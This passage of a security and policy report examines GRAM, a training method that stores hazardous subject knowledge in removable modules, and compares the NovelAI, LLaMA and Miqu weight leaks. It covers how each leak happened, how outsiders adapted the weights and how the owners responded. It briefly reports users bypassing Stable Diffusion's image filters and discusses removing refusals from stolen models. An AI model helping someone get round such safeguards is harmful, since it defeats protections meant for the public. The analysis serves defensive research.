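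For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a small group of weights, called a module, to every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the general weights learn from them only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. Deleting the module removes much of that knowledge and leaves the rest of the model almost unchanged. Each module can be kept or deleted, so one training run with four modules gives 16 possible combinations of knowledge.

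The researchers trained a model of 800 million weights with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject. They scored a model by how far through its training an ordinary model had been when it predicted text on the subject equally well. A score of 1 means as good as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.6 means as good as that model 60% of the way through training. Scores don't fall to zero after removal because predicting any text relies heavily on general knowledge of language.

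GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers hid the subject labels on half the training data, which is closer to real conditions. Filtering let the unlabelled virology papers through, and the filtered models scored 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack. GRAM scored 0.60 after deletion, apparently because the unlabelled sensitive papers had still mostly trained the right module.

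The knowledge stayed largely gone after retraining on about half a million tokens, but that was a weak test, since O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million. Roland and colleagues say that partial recovery is likely with much more data or computing power, even for filtered models. They tested no model larger than 5 billion weights, and they don't know how the later training that turns a model into an assistant would affect the separation. The performance gap between having a module and lacking it grew with the model's size. But they also report that larger models still did better than smaller ones on the subjects they were supposed to have lost, which is a worrying sign for a model hundreds of times bigger.

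In the July statement Anthropic published, Amodei mentioned this research as a possible way to make open models safer, since a developer could delete the sensitive modules before release. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

For a closed model, the protection after a theft would depend on which copy the thief took. A copy without the virology module would be much like a filtered model, but a thief with a complete copy could leave the module switched on. This is a problem because part of GRAM's appeal to a company is that one complete model can serve every customer, with modules turned on or off for each, and the machines that do this must hold all the modules.

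A developer worried about theft could instead put the reduced copy on most of its machines and keep the complete copy on a few well-guarded machines for vetted customers. The modules would be small enough to store separately, since each had about 49 million weights in the 800-million-weight model, roughly 6% of the total.

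## What happened after LLaMA, Miqu and NovelAI's model got out

Three models leaked onto the public internet between October 2022 and January 2024: an image generator from the subscription service NovelAI, Meta's language model LLaMA, and a Mistral language model that became known as Miqu. Researchers can't steal a leading company's model to see who would work on it, so these leaks are the closest substitute for that experiment.

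The LLaMA, Miqu and NovelAI leaks are old, and even the largest of the three models is much smaller than Kimi K3. All three leaked publicly, so they offer no direct evidence about a thief who keeps the file private.

### NovelAI's image model, October 2022

NovelAI started in June 2021 as a story-writing service. On 3 October 2022 it added an anime-style image generator, for $10 to $25 a month. Three days later hackers broke into its server and published the model and its training code (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023, *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*).

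Most of what outsiders needed to run the model was already free. NovelAI had built it on Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had released that August. Hobbyists were already running Stable Diffusion through the WebUI, a free program by a developer who used the name Automatic. The hackers had published NovelAI's code, and the company then explained how it had changed Stable Diffusion's architecture and training in a blog post, *NovelAI Improvements on Stable Diffusion*. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, said NovelAI had been about a week away from making its improvements public when the theft happened, according to a transcript from that month, imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*.

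The maker of the WebUI, a popular community program, publicly adapted it to the stolen NovelAI model within days. The Chinese community site novelai.dev logged on 10 October that a new version could run on a graphics card with only 4 gigabytes of memory. On 11 October, five days after the breach, another version added a setting that brought its pictures closer to those from NovelAI's paid service.

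Stability AI banned Automatic from its Discord server. Mostaque cited a "very strict no-support policy for stolen code" but said that Stability had not tried to get the WebUI taken off GitHub. On 13 October the main Reddit forum for Stable Diffusion dropped the program from its pinned guide. None of this seems to have hurt the program much, since a later hobbyist guide by Kev, *The Best Stable Diffusion Anime Models (Comparison)*, still tells readers to use it.

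NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, was slower. Download links were going dead by 19 October, when a request for readers to post backups appeared in the log, but the takedown notice in Hugging Face's public record is dated 22 November. Eight days later Anlatan (2022) asked GitHub to remove one repository and 23 copies of it. It complained that they linked to the leaked software and contained some of its server code, and that it had caught the same user twice. Judging by their names, the repositories offered a version for graphics cards with little memory.

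According to Kev, an anonymous Chinese hobbyist fine-tuned NovelAI's leaked weights into Anything V3, which became popular immediately. Others merged Anything V3 with NovelAI's original model and other anime models to make the OrangeMix series. Kev also writes that most popular anime models could "trace their lineage" to NovelAI's in some way.

Kev gives no source for any of this. The account of Anything V3 is specific and plausible, but the claim about most popular models is hard to assess because people merged these models repeatedly and often kept no record. Comparing the models' weights could test that claim. Fine-tuning usually leaves most weights near their starting values, so a descendant should resemble NovelAI's model more than it resembles ordinary Stable Diffusion.

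That comparison no longer requires a stolen file, because NovelAI has published the weights of what it calls its oldest anime model, for research and personal use. It uploaded the model, *nai-anime-v1-full*, around December 2024, judging by the dates on the model's page. By the following March the page had 48 likes and one discussion thread. Likes are a crude measure, but the authorised copy evidently drew far less interest than the stolen one had two years earlier. By then hobbyists had better models, some of them probably made from the stolen copy.

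Zhang and colleagues show that the leak of NovelAI's model affected people well beyond hobbyists. They studied 197,068 orders from January 2022 to February 2023 on a leading Chinese site for commissioning art. Because the model could draw only anime, they compared changes in the markets for anime characters and wallpapers. They report that the leak lowered average prices by 64% but raised the number of orders by 121% and revenue by 56%.

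Those can't all be ordinary percentages. If customers placed 2.21 times as many orders at 0.36 times the price, revenue would have fallen by a fifth. The figures are consistent as changes in logarithms, since −0.64 + 1.21 = 0.57. If so, prices fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75%.

NovelAI's stolen model changed a large market within months, helped by tutorials that spread on Chinese social media. The study can't separate the original model's effect from that of descendants such as Anything V3. Ordinary Stable Diffusion had also been free since August and may account for some of the change.

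### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It published the code but gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. On 2 or 3 March, someone posted a torrent for the weights on the message board 4chan. A torrent lets people download files from one another's computers. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* reports that somebody then proposed adding the torrent to Meta's GitHub page, next to the application form, to "save bandwidth".

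People copied LLaMA's weights to GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

A leaked internal memo by a Google researcher describes what happened next. Patel and Ahmad (2023) verified that it was genuine and published it on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, though they disagreed with its argument. The timeline below uses the memo's dates except for Vicuna, which it places on 19 March even though it links to an announcement dated 30 March.

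| Date in 2023 | Event | Days after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | LLaMA's weights appear on 4chan | 0 |
| 12 March | Artem Andreenko runs LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobby computer, very slowly | 9 |
| 13 March | Stanford announces Alpaca, a LLaMA trained to follow instructions | 10 |
| 18 March | Georgi Gerganov has a 4-bit LLaMA running at a practical speed on a MacBook's ordinary processor | 15 |
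| 25 March | The company Nomic creates GPT4All, a model and a collection of other people's models | 22 |
| 28 March | LLaMA-Adapter adds instruction-following and image input with an hour's training | 25 |
| 30 March | A group from several universities announces Vicuna, a better chat model | 27 |
| 3 April | Berkeley launches Koala, another chat model | 31 |
| 15 April | Open Assistant publishes a model and its training data | 43 |

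Outsiders had a good start because Meta had published the code and the adapter method behind much of the cheap training was already public. They still had to write software to run LLaMA on small machines. Gerganov's program grew into llama.cpp, so some of today's tools began as work on a model that had just leaked.

Stanford trained Alpaca but held back its weights while it talked to Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* warns that bad actors will use the leaked model while conscientious researchers respect Meta's terms. Withholding Alpaca's weights did not keep people from getting a similar model, because Eric Wang soon published a way to do the same kind of training with an adapter, in hours, on one gaming graphics card.

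The Google researcher thought that people could share such adapters free of Meta's licence, because an adapter is a separate file from the original weights. This was not a legal opinion, and a court might disagree. But adapters let outsiders publish their work on a leaked model without publishing the model itself. A site that removes the stolen weights might leave the adapters up, although they are useless without a copy of the weights.

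The gains over the original LLaMA looked large. *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023) reproduced a chart of the scores GPT-4 gave to several chat models' answers, with ChatGPT's score set at 100%. The 13-billion-weight LLaMA scored 68%, Alpaca 76%, Vicuna 92% and Google's Bard 93%. Training Vicuna cost about $300.

Even the memo's enthusiastic author called grading by GPT-4 suspect. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, so GPT-4 may have scored its answers highly just because they resembled those of its own model family.

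A better reason not to expect such gains from a stolen commercial model is that LLaMA had no training as an assistant when it leaked, so outsiders added a stage of development that Meta had left out. A finished commercial model has already had that training, so outsiders would have much less to improve, as with Phi 3.

It is also unclear how much of the work on LLaMA depended on the leak. Stanford, Berkeley and the universities behind Vicuna were the kind of institutions that could apply to Meta for the weights. Even Alfredo Ortega, a 4chan user who built a LLaMA chatbot on Discord that people deliberately prompted to produce hate speech, said the download was legitimate.

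According to the memo, much of the innovation was happening on the leaked weights, and individuals could join in before companies because they could claim "personal use" and were unlikely to be prosecuted. This is a reasonable explanation for the hobbyists' work, since they had little chance of getting Meta's approval. It fits the university models less well, and those had the most impressive scores.

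The researcher expected the community to have moved on from LLaMA soon anyway. On 28 March the chip company Cerebras published models it had trained from scratch, and Open Assistant showed that its data also worked on Pythia, a fully open model. Without the leak, people would probably have done similar things more slowly and with weaker models.

The researcher also predicted in the memo that outsiders would overtake Google and OpenAI, and argued that giant models were slowing Google down. Neither view has held up well, since the best open models still trail the closed ones and have become giant themselves. The researcher was more perceptive about Meta, which had "an entire planet's worth of free labor" working on its architecture and could put the results into its own products. A company that sells access to its model would gain much less from that labour, because the volunteers would also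 be giving away what it sells.

### Miqu, January 2024

On about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a language model with 70 billion weights on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. Its page gave a prompt format that matched Mistral's, so people guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that the model mostly matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in early community tests, and that it beat every model except GPT-4 on one benchmark.

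Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that Miqu was a compressed, watermarked copy of an old Mistral model, leaked by an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2 so it could quickly offer something to its first customers.

A watermark here is presumably a hidden mark that identifies a copy. Mensch did not explain how Mistral traced the leak, but a mark that differed between customers would have made tracing it easy.

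Miqu needed less adaptation than either of the earlier models because software for Llama 2 was widely available by then. Its compressed form was convenient to run but awkward to train further, since ordinary fine-tuning software expects higher-precision weights. VentureBeat reported that a user known as 152334H soon published an uncompressed version. The conversion could not restore the precision lost in Mistral's compression, but it produced a version that people could train.

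Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, thought fine-tuned versions of Miqu might beat GPT-4 "pretty soon". Hobbyists did fine-tune and merge Miqu, but there is much less evidence of what they achieved than for LLaMA.

Mistral made no visible effort to stop any of this. Mensch, its chief executive, jokingly suggested in a comment on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and the files stayed up. Mistral had little to lose because it was known for releasing models openly, this one was old, and Mensch was already promising something better.

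### The three leaks compared

| | NovelAI's model | LLaMA | Miqu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got out | 6 October 2022 | 2 or 3 March 2023 | About 28 January 2024 |
| How | Hackers broke into a server | A 4chan user posted weights that Meta had shared with researchers | A customer's employee posted a copy |
| Size | About 1 billion weights | 7 to 65 billion | 70 billion, already compressed |
| Closest public design | Stable Diffusion | Meta's own published code | Llama 2 |
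| Who had it legitimately | Only the company | Researchers Meta approved | Selected customers |
| Early outside work | A closer match to the paid service in 5 days | A working copy on a Raspberry Pi in 9 days, Alpaca in 10 | An uncompressed conversion within days |
| Owner's response | Takedown notices in November 2022 | Takedown requests, then an open successor in July | A request for credit |

These cases disprove the claim that a stolen model draws no community work at all. People began working openly on all three models within days, under their own names or steady pseudonyms, and the lack of permission deterred too few of them to matter. The cases are weaker evidence that people would do the same for a model stolen from a leading company today, because the conditions in all three were unusually favourable.

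Size is the largest difference. At 4 bits, the biggest LLaMA, with 65 billion weights, takes up about 33 gigabytes and Miqu 35, which an expensive home computer can hold. Willison ran the 13-billion-weight LLaMA on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory, and someone else fitted the biggest one onto a single Nvidia A100. Unsloth's smallest version of Kimi K3 is 594 gigabytes, 17 times the size of Miqu. Most of the hobbyists who worked on the leaked models could not have run a model that large.

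Outsiders could also learn the designs easily, because somebody had already published working code for each model or a close relative of it. None of these leaks resembles a theft of only the weights of a model whose architecture has unpublished rules, so they don't show whether outsiders could work those rules out.

Each leaked model was also among the best of its kind that anyone could download. The Google researcher called LLaMA the community's "first really capable foundation model". According to Kev, NovelAI had trained on millions of anime images when its best-known free rival, Waifu Diffusion, had trained on 300,000. A model stolen from a leading American company would probably also beat every open model for some months. The history of NovelAI's own late release suggests that volunteers wouldn't bother with the stolen model after that.

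The owners put up little resistance. Anlatan was a small company that took weeks to send the notices on record, Meta changed its mind within five months, and Mistral hardly objected. Anthropic would presumably respond faster and with more lawyers, as it did when Claude Code's source code leaked in 2026.

The leaks provide almost no evidence about removing refusals, so tests on open models remain the better guide. LLaMA had not been trained to refuse, so there was nothing to remove. Coverage of Miqu focused on its benchmark scores. Stable Diffusion had filters against sexual images, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) notes that users easily bypassed them because they had the weights. But those filters were separate software rather than refusals trained into the weights.

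Three cases are also a small sample, and a biased one, because reporters write about leaks that excite people. A mediocre leaked model that drew little interest would leave little trace. Mostaque mentioned in passing that the Stable Diffusion weights Stability had given to academics also leaked. Stability then published the model itself, so nobody could now tell which of the later work the leak made possible.

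### Since 2024

In the best-known incidents of 2025 and 2026, no model seems to have got out. The Claude Code leak did not seem to include Claude's model data, as 9to5Google noted, and by Quiroz-Gutierrez's account, the outsiders who got into Anthropic's Mythos apparently had no model file to pass on. Somebody may have posted a smaller company's weights without attracting much notice, but no leak of a leading model has become famous the way LLaMA's did.

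Similar leaks seem to have become rarer, for several possible reasons. Companies may guard their files better, and the files are now much bigger, so copying them takes longer and is easier to notice. Good open models also give people who just want a free model to tinker with less reason to steal or leak one. Meta, Mistral and NovelAI had each either handed out copies or been broken into, and a company that avoids both should leak less often. People may also have stolen weights without publishing them.

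The closest recent case is the October 2026 breach at Fireworks, in which the intruder reached some customers' unfinished models. If the intruder posts the models, outsiders may well treat them as they treated Miqu. If the intruder keeps them private, there will be no forum threads or takedown notices to study, however useful the weights prove.
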